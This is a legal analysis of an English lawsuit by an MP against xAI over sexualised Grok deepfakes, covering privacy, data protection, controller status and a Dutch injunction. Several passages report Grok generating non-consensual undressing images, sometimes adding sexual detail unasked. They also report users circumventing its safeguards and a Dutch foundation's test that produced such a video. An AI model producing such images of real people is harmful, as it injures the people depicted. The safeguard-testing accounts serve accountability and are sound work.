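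xAI also changed Grok in Minnesota after the ban took effect, and Frank took the changes into account, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. The state had argued that any financial harm to the company was minor because it could adjust the tool. Blocking a category of images in one state is a different task from recognising one woman in any picture a user might supply. Still, having altered Grok to comply with a law it was fighting, xAI will find it harder to tell the High Court that it cannot adapt the product to a legal order.

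## Whether an obviously fake image can be private information or personal data

xAI's argument that sensible people would not believe the remaining pictures mainly threatens Asato's privacy claim. The company could win this point and still lose the case on data protection.

### The two stages of a privacy claim

An English court decides a claim for misuse of private information in two stages. It first asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the claim fails if she did not. If she did, the court weighs her right to respect for private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, against the publisher's freedom of expression under Article 10.

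The test developed from Campbell v MGN (2004), in which the model Naomi Campbell sued the publisher of the Daily Mirror over a story about her treatment for drug addiction. The story included a photograph of her on a public street. In *Saving ‘Souls’*, a book chapter on deepfakes and English privacy law, Moosavian (2026) points out that the photograph was harmless on its own and became intrusive because it illustrated medical details. Asato can use this reasoning because Grok also started from pictures of her that anyone could see.

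Four years later, in Murray v Express Newspapers, a case about a photograph of J. K. Rowling's young son, the Court of Appeal listed what a judge should consider. The list includes who the claimant is, what she was doing and where, the purpose of the intrusion, whether she consented, how it affected her, and how the publisher got the information. Some of these factors are hard to apply to a deepfake, because the event it shows never happened. Consent and effect apply readily, and both favour Asato.

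In Bloomberg v ZXC (2022), a businessman sued a news organisation for reporting that a British law enforcement body was investigating him. The trial judge found that the information was private and that the balance favoured him, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary on its page *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)*. The Supreme Court upheld the result. Its judgment lists information that people can normally expect to keep private, including nudity, health, political opinions and the intimate details of relationships.

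When judges reach the stage of weighing privacy against freedom of expression, neither right has automatic priority. They consider whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the claimant is, and the publication's content and consequences. Moosavian discusses a picture's obvious falsity mainly at this stage, arguing that an openly fictional work deserves more weight as expression than a misleading one. xAI argues that because the pictures were obviously fake, Asato had no expectation of privacy. If the court accepts that, the privacy claim over those pictures fails. If it agrees with Moosavian, xAI must still explain what a sexualised picture of an MP adds to public debate.

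### False stories and doctored photographs

English judges have decided that false information can be private. In McKennitt v Ash (2006) the folk singer Loreena McKennitt won an order against a former friend's book about her. The Court of Appeal rejected the friend's argument that a complaint about falsehoods belonged in defamation. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that the question is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false". The Supreme Court took the same view in ZXC.

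P v Quigley (2008) is closer to Asato's case. A couple obtained an injunction against a novella that the defendant was threatening to put online. It portrayed them, thinly disguised, engaging in what the judgment called "unsavoury and fictitious sexual activities". Mr Justice Eady thought publication would plainly intrude on an intimate part of their lives.

But an obviously fake image differs from a false story that people might believe. Readers could have taken the McKennitt book as fact, and anyone who recognised the couple in the novella might have wondered how much of it was real. Moosavian finds three reasons why judges disregard falsity: Article 8 also protects reputation, judges do not want to settle disputed facts at an early hearing, and a false story attracts unwanted attention, partly because some people will believe it. In Cooper v Turrell (2011), for example, a chief executive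 had to tell his board and clients the truth about his health after the defendant wrongly said he had a brain tumour. Asato would not need to correct a picture that everyone knew was fake, but she would still have to put up with the attention.

xAI may find more room in a recent High Court judgment by Fordham (2025), in *Joseph Alexander Mullen v Oliver Lyles*. Mr Justice Fordham wrote that falsity hardly ever affects whether information is private, but that this principle "permits a nuanced approach", in words that Moosavian quotes. Some scholars also doubt that McKennitt settled the matter, because the book mixed true and untrue statements, according to Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, an article on privacy liability for fake intimate images.

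The cases on doctored photographs are less helpful than one might expect. Moosavian discusses two from Northern Ireland, and neither judge had to decide how the law treats a serious alteration. In J20 v Facebook (2016), a man said that somebody had altered a picture of him with a loyalist politician, but the judge found it genuine. In EC v Sunday Newspapers (2017), a newspaper had cropped and enlarged a man's own Facebook photographs, and the judge held that this did not distort them.

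An English case, GYH v Persons Unknown (2017), involved altered intimate images posted with false claims about a sex worker's health and conduct. Mr Justice Warby put the material as a whole towards the top of the range of what Article 8 protects. The ruling is useful to Asato, but he did not consider the images separately, and readers might have believed the accompanying claims.

Moosavian argues from these cases that the law would have a "logical gap" if a judge could stop a false written story about someone's sex life but not a deepfake of the same story. Judges generally regard pictures as more intrusive than words. Her argument is strong for a convincing fake but somewhat weaker for an unconvincing one, because she also relies on the ability of deepfakes to mislead.

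### The case for treating an open fake as fiction

xAI can build a serious argument on this difference. The wrong is misuse of private *information*. Asato's face was already public, as was the television interview. If the viewer learns nothing private from the source material and nothing private from the result, xAI can ask what private information it misused.

The European Court of Human Rights said something similar in Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria (2007). An artist had pasted photographs of public figures' faces, including a politician's, onto painted bodies engaged in sexual acts, and Austrian courts banned the painting from exhibition. The European Court held by a majority that the ban violated freedom of expression, and said the work "could hardly be understood to address details of" the politician's private life.

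The decision is xAI's best authority, though the facts differ. An artists' association was defending a satirical painting, which the artist had made in response to criticism of his earlier work. Someone had since covered the politician's figure with paint. Keren-Paz thinks it unclear whether the judges were laying down a principle or simply found the ban excessive. The judges also weighed competing rights, which xAI hopes to avoid.

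Other parts of the law may suit the injury better. Defamation has rules made for falsehoods, including a requirement of serious harm to reputation. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* warns that if claimants could recover damages for lost reputation in a privacy action, whether or not the information was true, the action would become "a clear rival to defamation". *Ahead of the algorithms*, by the law firm Farrer & Co, notes that harassment is another possible claim where a deepfake causes alarm or distress.

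Claims in defamation or harassment would do little for Asato. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), two television actors sued for defamation over pictures that showed their faces on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. The accompanying article explained that the pictures were fake, and the House of Lords held that a reader of the whole article would not think less of the actors. Harassment requires a course of conduct, which fits a user who repeatedly made pictures of Asato better than it fits the company whose software he used.

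If xAI is right, a claim in defamation or privacy fails when nobody believes the image is real. The company could defend that result by arguing that a free society lets people mock politicians with pictures that nobody takes literally. That argument is persuasive for the picture of Asato with a swastika, but much less so for pictures made to undress her.

### Intrusion without deception

Asato argues that an intrusion can take place without anyone being deceived. Strangers took her likeness, made it sexual and displayed it in public after she had refused. In Mullen, Fordham described the test partly as whether a person is protected from intrusion and "remains in control". On this view, the issue is who decides how others see a woman's body.

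Keren-Paz compares private information to a gene, which can exist in several versions, called alleles. If the gene is private, so is each version. Likewise, if a woman's naked body is a private subject, every depiction of it is private, whether accurate or invented. This fits McKennitt, where Longmore asked about the kind of information, not its truth.

He also cites evidence that disbelief does not prevent harm. In one set of experiments, telling people that a woman had *not* slapped her brother damaged her reputation about as much as telling them that she had. In another, people thought worse of someone after watching satire than after direct criticism. In a survey of public attitudes, respondents considered intimate deepfakes harmful and blameworthy even when they were labelled as fake.

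The evidence weakens the assumption that an openly fake image is harmless, but it does not show that the harm is a loss of privacy. The two experiments measured reputation, and the survey measured what people think of deepfakes, not what happens to their victims. Keren-Paz, the scholar who argues most fully for Asato's position, makes the case for liability "somewhat provisionally". A judge may notice that he is not certain liability belongs in privacy law and worries that it could become a form of censorship.

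A bolder answer would be that Asato has a right to control her image as such. In Reklos v Greece (2009), a case about a photographer who took pictures of a newborn baby in hospital without the parents' permission, the European Court of Human Rights said that protecting one's image "presupposes the right to control the use of that image". If the High Court adopted this approach in full, any deepfake of Asato would engage her rights, and its plausibility would affect only the weight given to them. English judges have quoted the passage but have repeatedly denied that English law contains a general image right. Moosavian herself warns against giving powerful public figures too much control over how others portray them. A judge would probably be cautious about recognising such a right for a serving politician.

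The narrower argument, that sexual depictions concern a private subject whether or not anyone believes them, seems more likely to succeed. Parliament has taken a similar approach in criminal law. The offence of sharing intimate images covers a photograph or film that "shows or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. This wording concerns what the picture looks like, not whether anyone believes it is real. A picture can look exactly like a photograph even when everyone in the thread saw a user ask Grok to make it.

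If Asato establishes an expectation of privacy in the sexual images, xAI will find it difficult to show that its interests outweigh her privacy. Moosavian (2026) expected this part of the claim to be fairly straightforward in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*, written in August before xAI had filed its defence. Courts give little weight to the publication of sexual pictures without consent, even when the claimant has a public role. In earlier cases, privacy has regularly outweighed tabloid publishers' commercial interests.

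### Why a fabricated picture can be personal data

Information about an identifiable person can be personal data even if it is false. In Nowak (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition includes opinions as well as facts, and that information can relate to somebody through its content, purpose or effect. English courts still generally follow EU decisions from that time.

A fake picture of Asato easily meets this definition. Users asked for pictures of her in particular, and she was recognisable in the result. Even if the picture's content was fictional, its purpose was to target her and its effect was on her. The solicitor Jon Belcher likewise writes in *Deepfakes & data misuse* that making deepfakes of real people amounts to processing personal data. According to a presentation published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a person's likeness is probably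 personal data, but false synthetic media attract no rights in confidence, the older area of law from which the English privacy claim developed.

Regulators have also treated such images as a data protection matter. On 23 February the Information Commissioner's Office and 60 authorities abroad issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of identifiable people, though it does not bind the High Court. *Deepfakes & Data*, by the law firm Myerson, reports that the statement called for robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information and arose from concerns about defamatory as well as intimate depictions.

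xAI has a further problem, because Grok needed real material to work from. The television interview behind the assault video was genuine footage of Asato, and therefore her personal data before anyone altered it. If a judge somehow decided that the finished fake was not information about her, the company would still have to justify what its software did with the original.

Whoever counts as the controller must therefore comply with the data protection rules, but this does not make every picture unlawful. Some of those rules fit an obviously fake image better than others.

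### Accuracy and sex life

The accuracy principle does not apply well to an obviously fake image. A controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data, and the Data Protection Act defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". A plainly invented picture is not incorrect or misleading about any fact, just as a caricature with an enormous nose is not misleading about the size of a politician's nose. xAI's point that viewers would not believe the image is real therefore has force under this principle.

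That argument, however, depends on the viewer knowing that the picture is fake. Asato could reasonably say that a realistic video becomes misleading once copies circulate without the user's request attached, though xAI would reply that it did not make the copies. The fairness principle matters more to her case, because it lets a judge object to a degrading picture without finding that it misled anyone.

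Article 9, which restricts the use of sensitive data, could apply to the images even though they are fake. It covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" a person's sex life. A fabricated scene can arguably concern Asato's sex life without revealing anything about it, just as a false rumour about an affair concerns somebody's marriage.

The EU's Court of Justice has given some support to this reading. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), it said that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The decision came after Brexit, so English judges may consider it but need not follow it. The case also concerned a company that collected information about people's use of websites and apps, where a mistaken inference could be believed. xAI could fairly argue that a wrong guess about someone's sex life is different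 from an obvious fiction.

Asato's position is also awkward, because the video shows preparations for an assault, and it seems perverse to call that part of her "sex life". A judge might accept the label anyway, since the rule is meant to give intimate matters extra protection. If so, xAI could not rely on its legitimate interests alone, because they are not enough to justify processing sensitive data. It would need one of the specific exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, or that Asato had manifestly made the data public herself. xAI would struggle to show that she had done so, because the scene never took place.

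### Three pictures compared

The answer probably differs for the realistic assault video, a picture of Asato in a bikini, and an implausible cartoon of her with a swastika.

| Image | Private information? | Personal data? | Sensitive data under Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic assault video | Probably | Yes | Arguable |
| Bikini picture | Uncertain | Yes | Probably not |
| Implausible political cartoon | Probably not | Yes, if she is recognisable | Probably not |

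For the video, the judge would need to decide whether it matters if viewers believed it was real. If a sexual depiction is private because of its subject, Asato succeeds without proving that any viewer was deceived. If belief does matter, the judge must decide whose belief counts, that of the people who saw Grok's original reply or that of those who came across the video later. The video's realism would then count heavily in her favour. Under Article 9, the question is whether an invented assault can "concern" her sex life, but she does not need to win that point to succeed under the other data protection rules.

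The bikini picture is the hardest of the three. People wear bikinis in public, and English law does not generally stop others from photographing them there, so xAI can argue that even a genuine bikini picture might not be private. But Asato did not choose to appear in one; users put her in it during a craze for undressing women. In Campbell, Lord Hope asked whether disclosure would substantially offend a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities. A judge applying that test here would have to consider the request and the surrounding posts as well as how much skin the picture shows. The date could also matter, because under the Murray factors a picture made after Asato's public refusal on 12 January is harder to defend than one made the day before.

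The judge could leave most of this aside in the data protection claim. The bikini picture is personal data whether or not it is intimate, so the dispute would be about whether xAI processed it fairly and had a lawful basis for doing so. The data protection claim may therefore matter most for the milder pictures, which xAI is most likely to have left online.

A privacy claim over the cartoon would probably fail because the cartoon comments on Asato's politics and discloses nothing intimate. The image would still be personal data, but the user's interest in political expression would make the processing much easier to justify. For the purposes of Article 9, the swastika reveals the user's opinion of Asato, not her own opinions.

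Keren-Paz illustrates the limit of this reasoning with a 2015 leaflet for a concert in Israel, which depicted Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. He considers the armband a fair attack, "if vile", because people could honestly hold that opinion of her politics. The undressing was unrelated to anything she had said or done, and he would let her sue over it even though nobody could have mistaken the leaflet for a photograph.

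## Whether the user or the developer answers for what Grok makes

xAI's lawyers say the company "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". If a judge accepts that xAI was therefore not the controller, Asato could prove that every picture is her personal data and still lose the data protection claim, because the duties she relies on fall on controllers. The answer depends on who decided what between a user's request and the picture that appeared on X.

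### The path of a request

Typically, a user tagged @grok under a photograph of a woman and asked for a change to it, and xAI's software then produced the altered image.

| Step | Who decides | What is known about the images of Asato |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user, who picks the person and describes the change | Not in dispute, but it is unclear when users supplied a photograph and when Grok found one |
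| System prompt | xAI | The wording is public; the version that applied to @grok in January is uncertain |
| Rewriting | xAI's language model | Asato says xAI admits it; the exact admission is unknown |
| Image model | xAI, which trained it | Asato says xAI admits building it |
| Filters | xAI | Asato alleges that xAI weakened them; which ones were running is unknown |
| Public reply | xAI, which set @grok to post its results | Asato says xAI admits publishing from an account it controls |

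According to xAI's guide for outside developers, which Apidog's *Image Generations* reproduces in a version from April 2025, a chat model revised each request before the image model received it. In the guide's example, a request for a cat in a tree became a description of a grey cat with green eyes, on a thick branch in a suburban garden, under a sunny sky. The guide covers an older model that generated pictures from text, and a different product from the @grok account. xAI's current documentation, *Image & Video Overview*, explains how to edit a photograph but doesn't mention any revision of requests. The guide makes Asato's account of the defence plausible, but it can't show what happened to requests about her.

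According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the @grok account gained the ability to edit pictures in about April 2025. In July of that year, xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. This was useful for ordinary photo editing, but it also made a sexualised picture of a real woman look more like her.

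The commissioner also reports that xAI operates @grok, which supports the most important part of Asato's argument about publication. xAI told the regulator that the account was "in many ways" like any other user's, but other users answer for what they post, so the comparison hardly helps the company. xAI also controls the account's instructions. In May 2025, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which implies that xAI decides which changes to authorise.

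Users could also make images with an "Edit Image" button, which X added in late December to pictures in posts, including other people's. The button sent them to Grok's website, where they could download the result or post it on X themselves. If any pictures of Asato were made this way, xAI made them but the user published them, so her lawyers will need to trace where each image came from.

### What makes a company a controller

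Article 4(7) of the UK GDPR defines a controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. The purposes are why someone uses the data, and the means are how they use it. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, altering and publishing it.

Under Article 26, parties that together determine the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who will carry out which duties, but the person whose data they use can exercise her rights against any of them. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for damage caused by the same processing is liable for all of that damage, and can then recover a share from the others. Asato therefore doesn't have to find the anonymous users or show that xAI acted alone.

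The EU's Court of Justice has set a low threshold for joint control. In Wirtschaftsakademie (2018), a German training company ran a Facebook page, and Facebook collected data about the visitors. The company received only anonymous statistics, but the court held that it was a joint controller because it had set up the page and chosen the criteria for the statistics. The court added that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility, since they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

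Fashion ID (2019) concerned an online clothing shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A court can therefore divide a chain of processing into separate operations and ask who controlled each.

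Both disputes were about whether the smaller party was a controller. Facebook's own status as a controller was hardly in question, because it had built and ran the system. The users who targeted Asato look more like the training company or the shop, because they started a process that somebody else had designed. These rulings make it easier to treat Grok's users as controllers alongside xAI, but give xAI little help in arguing that it isn't one. xAI's best reply is that Facebook wanted the visitors' data for its own advertising business, while xAI had no use for a picture of Asato.

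### The user's purpose and the company's

xAI has already tried a version of this argument in Canada. It told the commissioner that making a picture with Grok was "a collection, use and/or disclosure of information by the individual user". X Corp. likewise said that the user "initiated and determined" any use of personal information, and both companies described the users' purposes as personal and artistic. They had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted.

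The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the argument because the companies had collected the material and enabled its use through a tool that they built, hosted and offered commercially. Both companies disagreed with the findings. The test in Canadian law is whether a business collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activity, not whether it determines the purposes and means of processing. The Commissioner's report is therefore better evidence of how Grok works than of what an English judge will decide.

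Under Article 4(7), xAI would argue that only the user, who picked Asato and wanted to humiliate her, had a relevant purpose. It would say that if building the means were enough to make a company a controller, the maker of any photo editor would wrongly be the controller of every picture its customers altered.

Grok differs from a photo editor installed on a customer's computer, which need never send its maker the photograph. Requests to Grok went to xAI, whose software produced the picture under rules the company had written. xAI also had its own purpose, which was to run a popular service and sell subscriptions. That purpose did not concern Asato in particular, but the definition does not require it to. The argument about photo editors would be much stronger for a developer that released a model for people to run on their own machines and never saw what they made.

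The Court of Justice faced a similar problem in Google Spain (2014), where a man wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. The court held that Google was the controller of the data in its search results, even though it had not written the notices or singled him out. It rejected the argument that Google was not the controller because it had no control over other people's web pages. So a company can be the controller of data about someone it did not single out.

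xAI could fall back on a later search engine case, GC v CNIL (2019). The court held there that the restrictions on sensitive data apply to a search engine, but only within its responsibilities and powers, and in practice once a person has asked it to remove a link. By analogy, xAI might accept that it was a controller and say that its duties over a particular picture began when Asato complained about it. The analogy is imperfect. A search engine points to pages that already exist, whereas no picture of Asato existed until Grok made it.

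### The Russmedia ruling and its weight in England

In Russmedia, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice dealt with a platform that relied on prompt removal. An unknown person had used a Romanian online marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

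The court held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser. The company had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes, under terms that let it copy, distribute and alter what users posted, and had let them post anonymously. It should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. It could not avoid these duties by relying on the EU's protection for companies that only host other people's content.

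Asato's case closely resembles the Russmedia case and is stronger in one respect. Russmedia displayed an advertisement that a user had written, while xAI's software both made and posted the picture.

The High Court may take Russmedia into account but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the end of 2020. When the High Court interprets law that the United Kingdom inherited from the EU, it must still follow Court of Justice decisions made before then, including Wirtschaftsakademie, Fashion ID, Google Spain and GC, unless a higher English court has departed from them.

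A judge might well hesitate to follow Russmedia in requiring platforms to check users' posts before publication, because that duty would burden any platform heavily. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland also took a different view of the protection for hosts in CG v Facebook (2016), accepting that it could apply to a data protection claim for damages. But that protection covers information supplied by a user. Grok's users supplied a sentence and perhaps a photograph, and the finished picture came from xAI, so Asato can succeed without the most demanding parts of Russmedia.

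### Training, generating and publishing

Since Fashion ID allows a court to divide the processing, xAI could be the controller of some stages and not of others.

Responsibility is easiest to assign at the training stage. xAI chose the data and the method, and users had no part in it, so xAI was responsible for any personal data about Asato in the training set. But it is difficult for her to link training to her injury, since Grok could alter a photograph of her without having learned her face.

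Joint control seems the most natural description of the generation stage. The user decided whom the picture would show and roughly what it would depict, while xAI decided what Grok would add, what it would refuse and how closely the result would resemble Asato.

xAI's position is weakest on publication. Under the commissioner's account, anything @grok produced in a public thread was public by default, while results from Grok's own app reached other people only if the user shared a link. So xAI had a private way of delivering pictures and chose a public one for this account. X Corp. may have been a controller of publication too, but its absence from the lawsuit does not reduce what xAI would owe Asato. Later reposts are another matter, because other users chose to make them.

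Regulators' investigations differ in which conduct and which companies they cover. Ofcom's covers the sharing of the images on X but not the use of Grok to create them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining both creation and publication, but only by X's Irish company. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), opened investigations into both that company and xAI. These investigations are not findings and do not settle who controlled what, but they suggest that it would not be unusual for a judge to treat making a picture separately from posting it.

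The division would affect what Asato could win. If the judge held xAI responsible only for publication, Asato could recover damages for what @grok posted. But the court would have less reason to stop Grok from privately making pictures of her, which is a large part of what she wants.

### Who "uses" private information

The tort of misuse of private information has no definition of a controller, so Asato has to show that xAI itself misused the information. In Lloyd v Google (2021), a data protection case, Lord Leggatt described the privacy tort as involving "strict liability for deliberate acts". A defendant need not have intended to invade anyone's privacy, but it must have acted deliberately.

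Warren v DSG Retail (2021) shows why that matters. After hackers stole customers' details from a retailer, one customer sued the company for failing to protect the data. Mr Justice Saini struck out the privacy claim. He accepted that a misuse could be unintentional, but said it still required "a positive action" by the defendant, and the retailer had only failed to keep the hackers out.

If a judge applies this to Asato's case, her complaint that xAI had weak filters may not fit the privacy claim, because it is about a failure to prevent the pictures. Her complaint that xAI's account posted them fits much better. The allegations about design would then have to succeed under data protection law.

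xAI can answer that its software acted automatically and at the user's command. Two older cases give this some support. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published defamatory words that appeared in its search results, because users' searches produced the extracts automatically and Google merely facilitated them. In CBS Songs v Amstrad (1988), a copyright case, the House of Lords held that a company selling twin-deck tape recorders had not authorised its customers to copy music. They are better authority for the "neutral tool" description that xAI uses in its Texas lawsuit than anything in data protection law.

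The Google and Amstrad cases differ considerably from Grok's. Google's extracts repeated words from someone else's website. Amstrad lost control of its recorders when it sold them, and it had no part in what buyers copied. xAI kept running Grok, so it could change how Grok behaved or stop it from answering at any time.

What xAI knew could still matter. Eady thought that a publisher in defamation needed some awareness of what it was publishing, or at least to have assumed general responsibility for it. If a judge in Asato's case took the same approach, the dates would be important. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had begun investigating non-consensual sexual images on 28 December, about two weeks before users targeted Asato. On 12 January she refused publicly. By then the company knew about the general problem, but it may not have known about a particular picture of her until someone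 complained. Requiring knowledge of each picture would limit the privacy claim to those that xAI left up after a complaint. But the phrase "strict liability" in Lloyd suggests that the law does not require that much knowledge.

### When Grok adds a sexual detail

Suppose a user asks for an ordinary or only mildly suggestive video of Asato, and Grok makes it sexual. The user chose Asato as the subject, but xAI's software added the sexual detail she is complaining about. In that case, xAI can't answer her complaint by saying it "did not determine" the prompt.

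A controller determines the purposes and means of an operation, and still has its duties when the operation goes wrong. That would answer any argument by xAI that nobody chose the detail, since a model produces unexpected results and the company had no wish to humiliate an MP. For the same reason, Saini's remark that misuse can be unintentional helps Asato in the privacy claim.

The nearest English decision on generative AI is Getty Images v Stability AI (2025), a trade mark case. Stability's image generator sometimes put versions of the photo agency's watermarks on new pictures. The High Court found limited infringement and rejected the argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible. Trade mark law has its own test, so the decision does not settle Asato's claim. It is still unhelpful to xAI, because the watermarks, like the details alleged here, came from how the developer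 trained its system.

Asato would have to prove that Grok added the detail, and xAI might also contest the damages. If the user had already asked for a video of an assault, most of her distress may come from what he requested.

### When Grok does exactly what the user asked

xAI is in a stronger position if a user asks for an explicit picture of Asato and gets precisely that. The idea and the target were the user's, and xAI contributed only a system that complied.

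Article 25, the duty to build data protection into a system by design, matters most here. Under it, the question is whether xAI should have expected such requests and built Grok to refuse them, rather than who thought of the picture.

Article 25 binds controllers but does not make anyone a controller, a limit that Asato's language about design can obscure. The regulation's preamble says only that producers of products and services should be "encouraged" to consider data protection when they design them. If xAI was not a controller, Article 25 gives Asato no general claim against it for a badly designed product. She has to establish that xAI was a controller before the quality of its safeguards becomes relevant.

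If she wins that point, the misconduct of users is a much weaker defence. xAI still relies on it. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a statement of 23 November, issued in response to lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia, in which the company blames people who broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also says in the statement that Grok's protections are meant to refuse every request for explicit pictures of children or real people, which suggests that xAI now considers this practicable. That does not prove it was practicable in January, but the company would have to explain what had changed.

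In a 2023 case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were appropriate. It also held that a controller does not avoid paying compensation just because criminals caused the damage. The case was about data security, and the High Court need not follow it, but the reasoning applies readily to Article 25. The rule on proof would especially help Asato, because xAI has nearly all the evidence about how Grok worked.

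The Canadian findings suggest where xAI's evidence might be weak. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that the commissioner criticised both companies' privacy assessments for failing to anticipate that users might make sexualised deepfakes on a large scale, or for underestimating the added risk from @grok's public replies. The commissioner also concluded that stronger safeguards before launch could probably have reduced or prevented the harm while keeping the tool useful. Article 25 raises a similar question, although the English court would hear its own evidence.

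xAI's best reply concerns the particular requests. The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had disguised what they wanted. If the people who targeted Asato did so, a reasonable filter might have missed them, and a breach of Article 25 would not have caused her injury. If they asked plainly, two weeks after xAI had begun investigating requests of this kind, it is hard to see why Grok was still carrying them out.

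## What an Amsterdam court ordered Grok's owners to do

The Amsterdam District Court (2026) ordered xAI on 26 March, about ten weeks before Asato sued, to stop Grok from undressing people in pictures. It did not decide whether the company or its users were liable for the pictures. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the ruling the first binding injunction from a European court against an AI image generator over sexualised content made without consent. It is the closest existing model for the order Asato wants, although it protects different people and covers fewer kinds of picture.

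Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, brought the case with support from a fund for crime victims. It sued X.AI LLC, the company Asato is suing, along with X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Offlimits did not ask for damages. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect interests that many people share, so Offlimits did not have to name a victim, and the order could cover everyone living in the Netherlands.

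The ruling came seven weeks after Offlimits first wrote to the companies, on 4 February. Offlimits used a Dutch procedure called *kort geding*, in which a judge rules provisionally on an urgent matter. The judge decides what is plausible, usually without hearing witnesses, and a court that later tries the full case can disagree. According to Jahangir, Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

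### Whether the safeguards worked

The companies told the judge, E.A. Messer, that they shared Offlimits' aims of preventing sexual images of children and images that undressed real people without their consent. The two sides disagreed about whether the companies were doing enough and whether a court needed to order them to do more.

This made the case simpler than Asato's London claim, in which xAI disputes that the pictures it left online wronged her at all. The companies in Amsterdam did not dispute that Grok had processed the personal data of the person in Offlimits' main test. Messer held provisionally that the resulting video breached that person's data protection rights and privacy, and did not ask whether viewers would have believed it was real. Asato can cite this ruling, but it is weak authority because Messer gave little reasoning on a point the companies had barely contested.

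In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers said their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed users to make intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. They wrote that xAI had strengthened its safeguards for children around 4 January and that, since at least 20 January, it had imposed worldwide restrictions on pictures of real people in revealing clothing. At the hearing, they added that only paying subscribers could now generate images through the @grok account, so nobody could do it anonymously.

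Offlimits met the lawyers on 9 March and told them its own tests showed otherwise. After the meeting it gave Grok a photograph of a real person and got back a sexualised video of them undressing. Grok did not check whether the person had agreed, and the companies did not dispute that. Offlimits said this kind of abuse was still easy with either a free or a paid account. The hearing was three days later and the judge saw screenshots, although Cyprus Mail describes the test as a courtroom demonstration.

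Messer wrote that Offlimits had made the video on the same day that the companies issued their categorical denial. According to the judgment's own chronology, the denial was dated 6 March, three days before the video. On 9 March the lawyers sent a different letter, saying they could not verify Offlimits' claim and asking for the account details, the prompts and the results. The error exaggerates the contrast between the companies' position and the video, but it only slightly weakens the reasoning, because the companies were still denying the problem at the hearing on 12 March.

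The companies also said that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok had refused. Messer found that this did not remove the doubt. The companies had used only the version of Grok built into X, although people could also use Grok through its website and a separate app. Messer had already noted that the January safeguards apparently did not cover the app, and saw no reason why they shouldn't. There are other reasons to be cautious about the companies' test, since an image generator can respond differently to the same request and xAI could have changed its filters in the meantime.

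Offlimits sent the companies its examples only on 11 March, the day before the hearing, and its few successful attempts do not show how often the safeguards failed. But xAI claimed that Grok did not allow these images at all, and one video was enough to cast doubt on that. The evidence would have been weak against a claim that Grok refused nearly all such requests.

The companies told Judge Messer that it was technically impossible to guarantee complete compliance. Messer pointed out that this was inconsistent with their claim that Grok could not generate sexual images of children. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts specifying a child's age, because doing so was illegal. Offlimits had submitted images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. Messer did not decide whether those images were illegal, but treated them as a further reason to doubt the safeguards.

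### An order without a finding of liability

xAI argued in Amsterdam, as it later did in Texas and London, that responsibility lay with the user, who generated the image and used Grok "as a tool". Messer answered in paragraph 4.21 of the judgment that even if xAI was not liable, a court could still order it to act. xAI controlled what Grok could do, so it was the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable for them alongside the users.

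The reasoning separates liability for past harm from orders to prevent future harm. To decide liability, a court may need to examine each person's part in the harm. A preventive order can depend more on who is able to stop the harm. European courts have long ordered internet providers to block pirate websites on a similar basis, without finding that the providers had infringed copyright.

Judge Messer left open whether the companies were liable for particular images, but found it sufficiently plausible that they were unlawfully and culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse. The order therefore rests partly on a provisional view that they had done wrong.

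Messer also called xAI an "internet intermediary", a term that usually describes a company that carries or hosts other people's material. That is an odd description of xAI, whose software makes the pictures, and Asato would probably dispute it.

Asato can't rely on paragraph 4.21 alone for her data protection claim either, because section 167 of the Data Protection Act requires the court to find an infringement of her rights before it makes a compliance order. The paragraph is more useful for answering the practical objection that an order against xAI would punish the company for what users do.

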